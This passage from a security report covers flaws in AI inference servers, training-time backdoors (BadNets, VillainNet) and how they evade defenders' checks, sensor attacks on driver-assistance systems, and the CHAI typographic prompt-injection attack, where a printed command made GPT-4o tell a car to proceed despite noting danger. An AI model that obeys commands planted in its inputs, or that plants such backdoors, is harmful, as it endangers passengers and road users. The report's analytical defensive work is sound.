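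Researchers at Oligo Security, which sells tools for detecting such attacks, found this function in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024. *ShadowMQ* describes how they then found nearly identical code in other inference servers. Programmers had copied whole files between projects. The affected file in SGLang begins with the comment "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular's programmers borrowed from both for Max Server. The table is current as of November 2025, when Oligo published its account.

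| Software | CVE number | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | Replaced pickle with JSON, October 2024 |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Made a newer engine without the flaw the default, May 2025 |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | Added message authentication, May 2025 |
| Modular Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | Replaced pickle with MessagePack, June 2025 |
| SGLang | None given | Incomplete fix |
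| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | None given | No fix |

These responses give different levels of protection. JSON and MessagePack carry only data, so a message can no longer name a function to run. NVIDIA's fix makes the sender attach a code computed with a secret key, which blocks senders who don't have the key. An attacker who obtains the key, or takes over a machine that holds it, may still be able to send a harmful pickle.

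The severity of the flaws is less clear. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025) gives two severity scores for the Meta flaw, 6.3 and 9.3. Oligo calls the vLLM flaw critical, but vLLM's own advisory, in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* (2026), describes narrower conditions. The unsafe code ran on machines that connect to the primary vLLM host. An attacker would first have to take over that host or redirect traffic to their own machine, for instance by manipulating the local network. The flaw would therefore mainly help an attacker who had already broken into a deployment to spread through it.

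Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ ports open to the public internet. The company says some clearly belonged to inference servers, but ZeroMQ has many uses outside AI, so the total does not show how many machines are open to this attack.

### How training plants a backdoor

A file that contains only numbers, loaded by flawless software, can still hold a backdoor. In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg showed how to train one into a traffic-sign detector. They copied some of the training pictures, added a mark about the size of a Post-it note to each sign, and changed the label to the one they wanted. Then they trained the network in the usual way, which amounts to reducing

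error(ordinary pictures, correct labels) + error(marked pictures, attacker's labels).

A network can make both errors small because the mark doesn't appear in ordinary pictures. In one test that used a yellow square as the mark, the network misclassified more than 98% of the marked signs. The researchers found groups of neurons in a late layer that became active only when the mark was present, while the rest of the network behaved normally.

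An attacker who can change a finished model doesn't need its training data. *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes replacing a narrow strip of the network, running through all its layers, with a tiny network that the attacker trained separately to recognise the trigger. The attacker connects the strip's output only to the desired class. Because the strip is narrow, the rest of the model keeps most of its accuracy.

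### VillainNet: a backdoor in one part of an adaptive network

Some devices need to trade accuracy for speed as they run. Their software can do this with a SuperNet, a network containing many smaller subnetworks that differ in depth and width but share one set of weights. A car might use a large, slow subnetwork in a storm, when it drives slowly and visibility is poor, and a small, fast one in sunshine. One SuperNet design commonly used in research contains up to 10¹⁹ subnetworks.

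In *VillainNet* (ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security, 2025), Oygenblik, Vemulapalli and colleagues planted a backdoor that works in a chosen subnetwork of a SuperNet and hardly at all in most others. Ordinary poisoning can't do this, because the subnetworks share weights. When the researchers trained the whole SuperNet on marked pictures, the backdoor worked almost every time in practically all subnetworks. When they trained only the chosen subnetwork, it still worked more than 50% of the time in a large fraction of the others.

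Their solution was to train the other subnetworks to ignore the mark. At each step, the algorithm shows marked pictures to the target subnetwork and to a randomly selected one, and reduces

d × error(random subnetwork, correct labels) + p × error(target subnetwork, attacker's labels).

The number p, set to 3 in the main tests, controls how strongly training favours the backdoor. The number d, between 0 and 1, measures how much a subnetwork differs from the target. One version of d takes the difference in arithmetic operations per picture and divides it by the range across the SuperNet. Subnetworks in the smaller SuperNet need from 123 million to 445 million operations, a range of 322 million. If the target needs 230 million, a subnetwork that needs 214 million has d = 16/322, or about 0.05, while the largest has d = 215/322, or about 0.67. Training therefore suppresses the backdoor about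 13 times as strongly in the largest subnetwork as in the one that needs 214 million.

### The 99% success rate

Georgia Tech's press article *Researchers Warn AI ‘Blind Spot’ Could Allow Attackers to Hijack Self-Driving Vehicles* gives a 99% success rate for an attack that the researchers tested on image classification. They trained two SuperNets on pictures of German traffic signs and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small everyday pictures in ten classes. They put a coloured square on 10% of the training pictures, and counted the attack as successful when the target subnetwork gave a marked picture the attacker's label. The article also describes attackers taking control of a taxi and threatening its passengers, which the experiments did not test.

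Across 24 combinations of network, data set and target, the success rate ranged from 75.0% to 99.9% and reached 99% in half of them. It averaged about 98% on the everyday pictures but 94% on the traffic signs, which more closely resemble driving conditions. Accuracy on unmarked signs stayed at about 94% to 96%.

The backdoor sometimes also worked in subnetworks it didn't target. In one test on everyday pictures, it worked 72.3% of the time in the largest subnetwork, and in another, it worked 99.4% of the time in the smallest. The researchers didn't use a vehicle, and they selected subnetworks by size, not by weather. Their storm scenario illustrates how an attacker might use the method. The press article claims that the attack can affect any autonomous vehicle that runs on AI, but this is wrong according to the paper, because the attack needs a SuperNet.

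Still, the core result looks solid. Oygenblik's *VillainNet presented at CCS 25* reports that the conference's code and data reviewers awarded the project all three of their badges, including one for reproducible results.

### The 66-fold cost of checking

The other headline number, 66, is an estimate of how many subnetworks a defender must test on average to find one that reveals the backdoor. After ordinary poisoning, one test is enough because any subnetwork reveals it. The estimate comes from the smaller SuperNet trained on traffic signs. The researchers tested three targets with four versions of the attack, and for each of the 12 combinations they sampled 1,000 subnetworks and counted those in which the mark worked unusually often. If they counted 10, for example, a defender would need 1,000/10 = 100 tests on average.

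The 12 results range from about 15 to 250, and a few large values pull up the mean. The median is about 30. A defender who wants to be reasonably sure needs more tests than the average suggests, however. If a share q of the subnetworks stands out, a 95% chance of sampling at least one takes

ln(0.05)/ln(1 − q)

tests. That is about 90 when 33 of 1,000 stand out, the average over the 12 settings, and almost 750 when only four do.

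Even this assumes that the defender can recognise a backdoored subnetwork immediately. The researchers counted backdoored subnetworks by testing them with the attacker's trigger, which a real defender wouldn't have. In one setting, they classed 66 sampled subnetworks as detectable, although the trigger worked at most 8.53% of the time in any of them, compared with about 3% in a clean network. A tool that has to search for an unknown trigger would probably miss such a weak signal.

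However, a manufacturer doesn't have to sample subnetworks at random. The attacker in VillainNet must know how the car selects its subnetworks, and the manufacturer knows this too. If the car uses only 20 of them, 20 tests cover them all. The attacker must also balance concealment against the chance that the backdoor becomes active. A backdoor confined to one subnetwork out of 10¹⁹ may never become active, so the researchers also built versions that cover a range of similar sizes. In those, an average of 59 of 1,000 subnetworks stood out, compared with 15 for the most selective version.

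The attacker also needs access to the training process. Oygenblik and colleagues suggest this could come through an insider, malware on the training computers, or a pre-trained SuperNet offered for download. The last is plausible because training a SuperNet can take more than 1,000 hours on graphics processors, which gives companies a reason to reuse an existing one.

### What carries over to cars and headsets

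The vLLM attack doesn't carry over to a car's camera, because it requires sending a malformed JPEG 2000 file to a server that accepts files from strangers. A driver-assistance system mostly receives frames from its own cameras, and an attacker can't deliver such a file by putting a pattern on a roadside sign. The decoder flaw could matter in any device that opens outside files with the same library, such as a headset that plays downloaded videos. The attacker would need another way to learn a memory address, unless the device also returned its error messages.

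Many headsets send queries to a remote model, as the review by Zhang and colleagues described. A flaw in the inference server can affect users of these headsets even if the headset's own software is sound. An attacker who controls the server can read the camera images that users send and choose the replies that their headsets display.

Flaws like ShadowMQ could occur inside a vehicle, because driver-assistance software also consists of processes that exchange messages. The danger depends on whether an attacker can reach the port and whether the message format allows code to run. Unsafe model files are more likely to compromise a developer's computer than a vehicle, because drivers don't usually install models themselves. An engineer who loads a downloaded pickle file while building the next version may give an attacker access to the model before it ships.

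Backdoors carry over most easily from the training computer to the device, because they are part of the model's weights. A digital signature can stop somebody from replacing part of a model after the manufacturer has approved it, but it doesn't help if the model already had a backdoor when the manufacturer signed it.

The experiments are more relevant to cars than to headsets. BadNets and VillainNet both used pictures of traffic signs, and *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2022) concerns lane detection, which directly affects steering. The experiments on vLLM, ShadowMQ and VillainNet didn't involve a headset, so the argument that headsets are vulnerable relies on their running similar models and depending on similar servers.

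The operator of a server can install a new version of vLLM as soon as it is released, while the owner of a car or headset has to wait for the manufacturer to test and distribute an update. A backdoor in a model can take even longer to repair, because the manufacturer must first discover that the model was compromised.

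## How sensor attacks reach driver-assistance functions

An attacker can use a sticker, a projector or a laser to change what a driver-assistance system's sensors measure, without breaking into its software. The error affects how the car moves only if it persists through several stages of processing. A detector finds objects, signs and lane lines in each frame of sensor data. A tracker links the detections from one frame to the next, and fusion software combines the results of different sensors. The planner and controller then act on the result.

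Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, analysed 121 papers on cars, ground robots and drones to work out what an error needs to get through this chain. The attacker usually has to control the error closely (precision) and make it last for many frames (continuity). Distance also matters, because a false obstacle 80 metres away doesn't yet force a car to brake hard. The analysis assumes separate stages, so it fits openpilot less well, where two networks jointly handle much of the processing.

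### Signs, lane markings and stripes

In a hiding attack, somebody sticks a printed pattern on a real sign so that the detector doesn't report it. In an appearing attack, they put up a poster that the detector reports as a sign. The pattern stays the same while the car's view of it changes, so attackers optimise it over many simulated views. If p is the pattern and each t is a combination of distance, angle and lighting, they look for the p that minimises

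average over all t of error(detector's output for p viewed under t, attacker's chosen output).

This method, expectation over transformation, favours patterns that work in many views over patterns that work perfectly in one.

A missed sign causes harm only in some situations. Ismail (2026) points out in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* that a self-driving car will still detect cross traffic and brake if it misses a stop sign, although signs worded as commands may defeat that safeguard in systems that use language models.

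False lane markings affect the car's movement more directly, because lane-keeping software steers by the lines it detects. In 2021, Takami Sato and colleagues showed in simulation that a printed patch resembling dirt on the road could make openpilot leave its lane. Even a small steering error can be enough. If a false line turns a car by one degree at 20 metres per second, the car drifts sideways at 20 × sin(1°), or about 0.35 metres per second. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres on each side, so it reaches the edge in about 2.4 seconds. The attack must last that long, and an attentive driver may correct the steering first. Radar doesn't help, because it doesn't detect painted lines.

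Patterns can also falsify distance. In September 2026, University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reported that repeated black and white stripes can make a vehicle misjudge how far away an obstacle is. The reason is easiest to see in a stereo camera, which finds the same point in two images and calculates

distance = focal length × camera spacing / shift between the images.

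In a stereo system with a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras 0.3 metres apart, an object that shifts by 15 pixels between the two images is 20 metres away. If the object has stripes that repeat every 10 pixels and the software matches one stripe with its neighbour, it measures a shift of 25 or 5 pixels and calculates a distance of 12 or 60 metres. The shorter distance could cause needless braking, and the longer one could delay necessary braking.

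### Projected phantoms and pulsed light

A projector can display a person or a sign on a road or wall and leave no trace. *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021), a survey of attacks and defences, describes an experiment in which a vehicle treated projected traffic signs as real. In 2020, Ben Nassi and colleagues studied "split-second" phantoms, which appear so briefly that a driver can easily miss them.

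A phantom of this kind is only light projected onto a surface such as a road or wall. LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses, detects the surface but not the phantom, and radar receives no echo from the phantom. Data from either sensor could therefore conflict with the camera's. A camera-only system has to rely on clues in the images, such as whether the object's size and movement make sense over several frames. Projection also works poorly in bright daylight.

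Attackers can aim light at the camera instead of the scene. *Remote Perception Attacks against Camera-based Object Recognition Systems and Countermeasures* (2023) demonstrated light patterns that create or alter objects in the camera's image through lens flare, the stray reflections that a bright light causes inside a lens. A newer attack targets cameras that combine several exposures to capture scenes with both bright and dark areas. Laskov (2026) reports in *Hacking traffic cams, DVRs, and autonomous cars with a flashlight* that rapid pulses from a strong commercial flashlight can leave the combined image too dark, too bright or distorted. This may hide an object, but creating a chosen object requires much more precise control.

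### Injected and removed LiDAR points

A LiDAR calculates the distance to each point from the time a pulse takes to return:

distance = speed of light × time / 2.

An attacker can fire a laser at a lidar sensor with a chosen delay, so that the pulse resembles an echo. Ten metres of apparent distance corresponds to a delay of about 67 nanoseconds, and a timing error of one nanosecond moves the false point by 15 centimetres.

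Injecting false points into lidar data doesn't always make the software detect an obstacle. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019), researchers injected points without tailoring them to the detector in Apollo, Baidu's open-source self-driving software, and it detected no obstacle in any of these attempts. A real car about 7 metres ahead returned a much wider cluster, with many more points, than the researchers' laser could produce.

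Attackers overcame this by optimising the positions of a few points until the detector reported a vehicle. The attack exploits a flaw in the model, which accepts a cluster of points that doesn't resemble a complete car. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) extended the attack to detectors whose workings the attacker doesn't know. The goal was to make the detector report a false car 5 to 8 metres ahead, which can make a fast-moving vehicle brake hard in Apollo's simulator. The review *SoK* (2022) adds that a false obstacle at a junction could hold a car at a green light.

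An attacker can hide an object, such as a pedestrian or car, by overwriting or masking its genuine echoes so that the detector receives too few points to report it. This is usually more dangerous than creating a false obstacle because the attacked vehicle may not brake at all, but the attacker has to keep the object hidden as the vehicle approaches.

Both attacks are harder at short range because a nearby object returns a dense set of points, and the attacker has to imitate or suppress most of them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that faking an object less than 5 metres from a modern sensor with a robust detector remains difficult. Newer LiDARs also randomly vary the timing of their pulses or give each pulse a recognisable signature, which helps them reject an attacker's laser.

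A mirror avoids those protections because it returns the sensor's own pulses. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) introduced flat mirrors as a cheap way to deceive LiDAR. Suppose a beam travels 20 metres to a mirror and another 10 metres to a parked car. The LiDAR records a car 30 metres away in the original direction of the beam, behind the mirror. This false car is a hazard only if the vehicle's path passes through that point.

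*MirrorGuard* (2026) examines this attack with a single roadside mirror board, which can reflect a parked car or the approaching vehicle itself. The attacker needs no electronics and no knowledge of the vehicle's software. However, the board can't follow the vehicle, so the attacker has to position it for a route and speed they don't control. The study covers single drive-bys, but not bad weather or attempts to hide real objects.

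Detectors can also learn to associate objects with the empty areas behind them, where the laser can't reach. In *Invisible but Detected*, Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues exploited this with false shadows, testing at distances from 1 to 14 metres.

### Tape over a LiDAR or camera

In August 2026, researchers from Munich presented the perspective-shift attack at USENIX's symposium on vehicle security. The attacker places a special tape over a LiDAR or camera (Laskov, 2026, *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches*). In earlier experiments, concave and convex lenses had misled camera models that estimate distance.

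A small optical change can cause a large position error at long range. If a material bent incoming light by 2 degrees, an object 50 metres ahead would appear about 1.7 metres (50 × tan(2°)) to one side, or roughly half a lane. At 10 metres the error would be only 35 centimetres. These figures illustrate the geometry and are not measurements of the attack.

Tape on the car affects every frame, whereas the car drives past a sign or mirror within seconds. The attacker has to touch the vehicle, though, and the owner may notice the tape. If the tape covers only one sensor, comparing its output with another sensor's could reveal the shift. Software that continually recalibrates a camera might even correct a uniform shift, as it would if the camera had turned slightly. Laskov reports no success rates or driving tests, so his account doesn't show that the attack endangers production cars.

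### Radar

Many automotive radars transmit a radio signal whose frequency rises steadily. By the time an echo returns, the transmitted frequency has risen further, and the radar calculates the distance to the object from the difference between the two frequencies. An attacker who imitates the signal with a different delay can make the radar detect an object that isn't there or place a real one at the wrong distance. Strong interference can also hide objects by saturating the receiver.

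The attacker doesn't always need to know the radar's settings. Zhang and colleagues describe attacks in which the attacker observes the signal to estimate its timing and slope, then predicts later transmissions. They also describe passive tags that create or hide objects without transmitting anything. These attacks affect important functions such as automatic emergency braking and blind-spot warnings, which often rely on radar. However, the attacking signal weakens with distance, and radars that randomly vary their frequency pattern are harder to imitate.

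### What tracking absorbs

Suppose one of these attacks moves a detected car by a metre in a single frame. A tracker predicts where the car should be and adjusts that prediction only partly towards the new measurement. A simple version calculates

new estimate = prediction + g × (measurement − prediction),

where g is between 0 and 1. With g = 0.2, a false shift of one metre moves the estimate of a stationary car by 20 centimetres. If the same false measurement lasts for ten frames, the estimate moves by 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 centimetres. Trackers also commonly ignore measurements too far from the prediction, so an attacker may have to increase the shift gradually.

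A tracker also tolerates missed detections. If it drops an object after ten consecutive misses, and an attack hides the object in each frame with an independent probability of 70%, the chance of hiding it in ten given consecutive frames is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. At 95% per frame, the chance is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. An attack that usually succeeds on single frames may therefore fail against the tracker.

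However, the attacker has more than one chance to cause ten misses in a row. At 20 frames per second, two seconds of driving produce 40 frames. Under the same assumptions, the chance of at least one run of ten misses in those 40 frames is about 26% if each frame has a 70% chance of a miss, and more than 99% if each has a 95% chance. Even then, the car is in danger only if the run occurs when it needs to brake.

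Real frames aren't independent. A car travelling at 20 metres per second moves only one metre between frames, so distance, angle and light barely change from one frame to the next. If an attack works in one frame, it will probably work in the next. At one extreme, it might work in every frame on 70% of approaches and in no frame on the rest. The chance of ten successes in a row would then be 70%, compared with 3% if frames were independent. At the other extreme, successes might alternate with failures so regularly that ten successes in a row never occur. Both cases can have the same average per-frame success rate, so the average can't be used to tell them apart.

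*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) cites evidence that LiDAR errors caused by specially designed objects persist over time and remain plausible in later processing stages. Multiplying per-frame rates would therefore underestimate how often such attacks succeed.

Tracking can also make an error worse. Zhang and colleagues tested this on nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives, by switching a nearby object's label between car and motorcycle. After half a second, the tracker discarded the car's original track and its history. The replacement track was too new for the software to predict the object's movement. The attack did not need to hide the object. However, the researchers changed the labels in software and did not show that an attacker could produce this effect on a road.

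Prediction software can make a car brake for a distant false object. A false vehicle 30 metres away may not require hard braking by itself, but if it appears to move steadily towards the car's path, the software may predict a collision and brake. The attacker then doesn't need to fake an object at very short range, but must control the false vehicle's apparent movement over many frames.

### How fusion helps and fails

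A second sensor can stop an attack on the first, depending on how the software combines their readings. If a car brakes when either its camera or its LiDAR detects an obstacle, an attacker has to fool both to hide one, but can cause needless braking by fooling either. If the car brakes only when both detect an obstacle, the attacker has to fool both to cause needless braking, but can hide a real obstacle by fooling either. More complex fusion methods weight the sensors' readings, but they don't entirely avoid this trade-off.

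Researchers have rarely tested their attacks against sensor fusion. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation that Zhang and colleagues examined, only four had been tested this way. Success against a single sensor is weak evidence that an attack would work on a car that combines several, though it is more informative about driver-assistance systems that rely on cameras alone.

In 2022, researchers at Duke University showed how an attacker can fool systems that combine camera and LiDAR data by tampering with only the LiDAR. The area a car takes up in a camera image corresponds to a region of space that widens with distance. The researchers added LiDAR points within that region, in front of or behind the real car, so the points were in the same direction as the car in the image but at the wrong distance. All eight perception algorithms they tested were vulnerable, including some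 that combined camera and LiDAR data.

Duke University's *WARNING* (2022) reports that a sensor attack can make a nearby object appear closer or farther away without being detected. Autonomous Vehicle International puts the shift at several metres and reports that it can mislead adaptive cruise control about whether the car ahead is speeding up or slowing down. This is an integration flaw, because the fusion software accepts a distance that the camera can't confirm.

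An attacker can also target the camera and the LiDAR together, as *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) does with coordinated attacks. The false objects that the two sensors detect have to match in position and time, which is harder to achieve than fooling either sensor alone.

Delaying one sensor's data may be easier, since the attacker doesn't have to create a particular object. When Zhang and colleagues delayed recorded LiDAR data by one second, a widely used fusion model missed a vehicle only 10 metres ahead. A car moving at 20 metres per second would travel twice that distance during the delay. Software that compares the time stamps of both sensors could reject the old data.

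### From a wrong object to a wrong manoeuvre

The planner may still ignore a false object because it is outside the car's path, too far away or moving in a harmless direction. In one attack, researchers placed objects around a parked car so that errors in its detected position made the software predict that it would move. Zhang and colleagues point out that Apollo may not make this prediction, because it smooths measured paths and can disable prediction for objects that move too slowly. Researchers who connect a detector directly to a prediction model leave out these protections and can overestimate the danger.

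Attackers can also exploit planning rules. Some planners brake or make a detour when objects stand at certain positions near the road, even when the objects don't block the way. An attacker who finds such a position only needs to place an ordinary object there. Better detection won't prevent this because the detector already identifies the object correctly.

As with the research vehicles described earlier, limits on the controller's commands don't stop a smooth movement towards a wrong target. In a driver-assistance system, the driver is the last safeguard. Drivers have more time to correct a slow drift out of the lane than to override unexpected hard braking, which may cause a rear-end collision before they can react.

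### Tests on production cars

Claims that such attacks work on production cars date back to at least 2019. *Advancing Security in Software-Defined Vehicles* (Sghaier, Hammi and colleagues, 2025) recounts a remote attack that made a Tesla Model S detect objects that weren't there or miss real ones. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system, using altered signs in real driving conditions. These results show that individual products were vulnerable, but not how common the problem was.

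Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. To protect the manufacturers, they said only that the cars were four of these five models: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

The researchers used hiding attacks on stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs. They had no access to the cars' software, so they optimised patterns on two open detectors, using three published methods (RP2, SIB and FTE). On sunny afternoons, they drove each car past the printed signs on the roof of a parking structure, starting about 50 metres away and travelling at only 5 mph for safety. Some cars recognised only one kind of sign, which left 30 combinations of car, sign, method and detector. The researchers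 tested each one three times.

The cars recognised the unaltered signs in every run. The attacks failed all three times in 28 of the 30 combinations and succeeded all three times in the other two, a success rate of 6.67%. The original papers reported an average of 51.6% for patterns used on models other than the ones they were built for. FTE had the highest published rate, 89.8%, but failed on all four cars. In both successful combinations, the attack hid a stop sign from the same car, which still recognised every altered speed-limit sign.

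One likely reason is that many cars store a sign after detecting it. The researchers showed a sign to each stationary car for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to 60 seconds and drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory. Because these cars store a sign after one brief detection, an attack that hides a sign must work throughout the approach, whereas a false sign needs to be detected only once.

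Wang and colleagues turned this into a formula. Divide the approach into m periods, each just long enough for the car to store a sign, and let f₁ to fₘ be the attack's success rates in those periods. A hiding attack succeeds with probability

f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ,

while an appearing attack succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ).

With five periods and a success rate of 50% in each, the results are about 3% for hiding and 97% for appearing.

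The researchers applied the formula to printed stop signs they photographed outdoors. This time the attacker had full knowledge of the detector. The last row averages the result over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and storage times of up to one second.

| Distance from the sign | RP2 | SIB | FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25–30 m | 100% | 100% | 74.5% |
| 20–25 m | 99.9% | 100% | 47.8% |
| 15–20 m | 65.4% | 99.2% | 3.1% |
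| 10–15 m | 23.8% | 82.0% | 13.6% |
| 5–10 m | 10.0% | 56.6% | 57.1% |
| 0–5 m | 41.8% | 84.6% | 88.9% |
| Average per frame | 56.8% | 87.1% | 47.5% |
| Whole approach | 6.6% | 45.1% | 5.2% |

RP2 hides the sign almost perfectly beyond 20 metres but mostly fails between 5 and 15 metres, where the car has several chances to detect it. The average is misleading because the failures are concentrated at those shorter distances. For SIB's appearing version, the formula gives 87.6% when the attacker has full knowledge of the detector and 64.2% on other models, compared with 45.1% and 12.4% for its hiding version.

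The formula multiplies the rates as if the periods were independent, although they share the same sign, weather and sunlight. If an attack tends to work throughout some approaches and fail throughout others, its real chance of hiding a sign is higher than the formula gives.

The tests on cars may also have made the hiding attacks look weaker than they would be in traffic, because driving at 5 mph gave the cars more chances to detect each sign. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at that speed, compared with less than four seconds at 30 mph. Three failures also don't rule out occasional success, since an attack with a true success rate of 63% would fail three times in a row about 5% of the time. The researchers didn't test false signs on the cars, even though their analysis suggests that these are the greater threat.

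Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This is too high because it counts all sales of five brands, but they tested only one model from each of four. They also counted an attack as successful when the car failed to display the sign at the right time. A missing symbol on the dashboard can mislead a driver who relies on it, but the car has not made a dangerous manoeuvre.

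In 2025, Takami Sato and colleagues reported tests of a laser system that automatically tracks a moving car and aims at its LiDAR. They attacked from as far as 110 metres away. When the car was travelling at 60 km/h, they removed objects from its LiDAR data with a success rate of at least 96% until it was about 20 metres away, roughly its braking distance. These results weaken the objection that LiDAR attacks work only on stationary sensors in a laboratory. However, the attacker still needs specialised equipment and a clear line to the sensor, and many production driver-assistance systems have no LiDAR.

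## Language models that drive or talk to the driver

Language models have two uses in cars. A cabin assistant answers the driver, calls outside services and controls functions such as the air conditioning. A driving model is a vision-language model that interprets camera images of the road and chooses a manoeuvre. Conventional systems use separate detectors, trackers and planners for this.

Cabin assistants that use language models are already in production. *Agent2Agent Threats in Safety-Critical LLM Assistants* (Stappen, Turan and colleagues, 2026) lists BMW's Intelligent Personal Assistant, which uses Amazon's Alexa language model; Volkswagen's IDA, which uses ChatGPT; and Mercedes-Benz's MBUX Virtual Assistant, which uses Google's Gemini. Such assistants can operate the windows and lights, make reservations and learn the driver's preferences.

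The driving models in the attacks described below are research prototypes. One of them, DriveLM, takes images from six cameras, three facing forward and three facing back. It asks a vision-language model a series of questions about the images, such as what is ahead and whether there is a pedestrian, and then asks for an action. *Robustness of LLM-enabled vehicle trajectory prediction under data security threats* (2025) notes that there is still little research on attacks against language models in transport. Most of this research concerns models that process images, and some of the attacks put misleading text in the picture.

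### How CHAI designs a sign

A typographic attack uses readable text to change a model's output. It can work on a driving model because the words on a sign enter the same input sequence as the developer's instructions. The most detailed test is *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025), short for "command hijacking against embodied AI". *CHAI* assumes that the attacker can't tamper with the vehicle or its software but can put a sign where the vehicle's camera will see it. The attacker also knows the task and the developer's instructions, and can query the same model beforehand.

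Showing a model a sign with a command on it often isn't enough to change what it does. In one example, GPT-4o correctly stopped for pedestrians despite a sign telling it to go on. When the researchers changed only the sign's colours, the model proceeded. CHAI therefore searches for the wording first and then for the best combination of wording and appearance.

In the first stage, a second language model receives a description of the task and proposes a short command. The software draws the command on a sign in strongly contrasting colours, adds the sign to several pictures of the scene and records how often the target model gives the answer the attacker wants. The second model uses these results to propose another command. The researchers stopped at ten commands to limit the number of queries.

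In the second stage, the software chooses one of these phrases and, for the driving and landing tasks, the colours of the letters and the background. Each colour consists of three numbers from 0 to 255, so there are 256⁶, or about 281 trillion, colour combinations for every phrase. The attacker can't try them all and has no access to the model's gradients, so the software draws signs at random, tests them, keeps the best ones and makes similar signs more likely in the next round. In a simplified version, each of the ten phrases starts with a probability of 10%. If six of the ten best signs carry the same phrase, its probability rises to 60%.

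Throughout, the attacker looks for the one sign that maximises

number of pictures for which the model's answer = the attacker's chosen answer.

As with the printed patterns for road signs, optimising over several views makes the attack more reliable. In the drone-landing task, signs optimised for a single picture succeeded 84.4% of the time on that picture but only 48.4% on new ones. A sign optimised for many pictures succeeded about 72% of the time on both those pictures and new ones.

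### What the 81.8% measures

Burbano and colleagues tested two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and the smaller open model InternVL2.5 8B, on three tasks. In the landing task, a drone had to choose between an empty roof and a crowded one, and the attacker put a sign on the crowded roof. In the tracking task, the CloudTrack software searched for a police car, and the attacker labelled a civilian car as one. In the driving task, the attacker tried to make DriveLM choose a different action from its usual one, such as driving on when people were crossing.

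The attack success rate is the share of pictures for which the model gave the answer the attacker wanted. The table compares CHAI with SceneTAP, an earlier method that uses a model to choose the text and its position for each picture in a single attempt.

| Task | Model | No attack | SceneTAP | CHAI | CHAI, new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | GPT-4o | 0% | 6.3% | 72.8% | 71.4% |
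| Drone landing | InternVL | 15.5% | 26.5% | 66.4% | 52.2% |
| CloudTrack | GPT-4o | 0% | 77.0% | 92.0% | 91.0% |
| CloudTrack | InternVL | 14.5% | 42.5% | 92.5% | 66.5% |
| DriveLM | GPT-4o | 6.2% | 55.7% | 81.8% | 81.9% |
| DriveLM | InternVL | 29.4% | 47.7% | 54.7% | 51.3% |

Press reports give 81.8% for DriveLM, which is the GPT-4o result. They also give 68.1% for drone landing, but the figure in the paper is 72.8%. The lower figure may come from an earlier version.

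The driving result for InternVL is much weaker than it looks, because the model gave the attacker's answer for 29.4% of the pictures even with no sign present. On new pictures the rate without a sign was 33.1%, so CHAI added only 18 percentage points, and the paper gives a margin of about 15 points on both figures. Burbano and colleagues attribute the attack's better results on GPT-4o to that model's greater skill at reading text. If they are right, a model that reads road signs more reliably may also be easier to mislead with a false one.

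Wording usually mattered more than colour. In driving tests where the attacker wanted GPT-4o to proceed, the attack succeeded 58.3% of the time with a poorly chosen phrase in optimised colours and 66.2% with a well-chosen phrase in plain colours. Optimising both raised the rate to 84.2%. Colour made a larger difference in the landing task, where optimising it raised the success rate against GPT-4o from 25.5% to 72.8%.

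All these figures come from answers to still images, and the whole collection contains just over a hundred. The researchers also ran the landing task as a continuous flight in a simulator. The drone always landed on the safe roof when the sign was absent, but landed on the hazardous roof in 92% of runs when it was present. This is better evidence of a physical effect, because the attack had to determine where the drone landed even as the camera's position and the lighting changed during the approach.

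### The small robotic car

For the test outside a simulator, Burbano and colleagues used a small robotic car with a front camera. They placed a second robotic car in its path, so that the correct command was to stop, and printed a sign designed to make the model proceed. They put the sign either on the second car or beside the route.

GPT-4o gave the wrong command in 4.3% of cases with no sign, 87.8% with the sign on the other car and 92.5% with the sign beside the route. InternVL's rates in the same three conditions were 17.4%, 54.3% and 42.1%. In one explanation, GPT-4o mentioned that the car might hit something, then cited the sign as evidence that it was safe to go on. The model had recognised the danger, so better object detection alone wouldn't have prevented the error.

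The paper defines success here as a command that makes the car drive forward and collide. But it describes the evaluation as a series of photographs with different lighting and positions, so the percentages are best read as rates of wrong commands. They don't measure how often a full-size car would crash at traffic speed. Such a car might have only seconds to read the sign, and it would probably have other sensors.

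### PhysPatch: a pattern instead of words

Guo, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *PhysPatch*, attacked driving decisions using an image patch with no readable text. They tried to make the model report a stop sign that wasn't there, which could make a car brake for no reason. The patch covers 120 by 120 pixels of a 1,600 by 900 picture, or 1% of its area. In the digital tests, the attack changed each colour value inside the patch by at most 16 of 255 steps.

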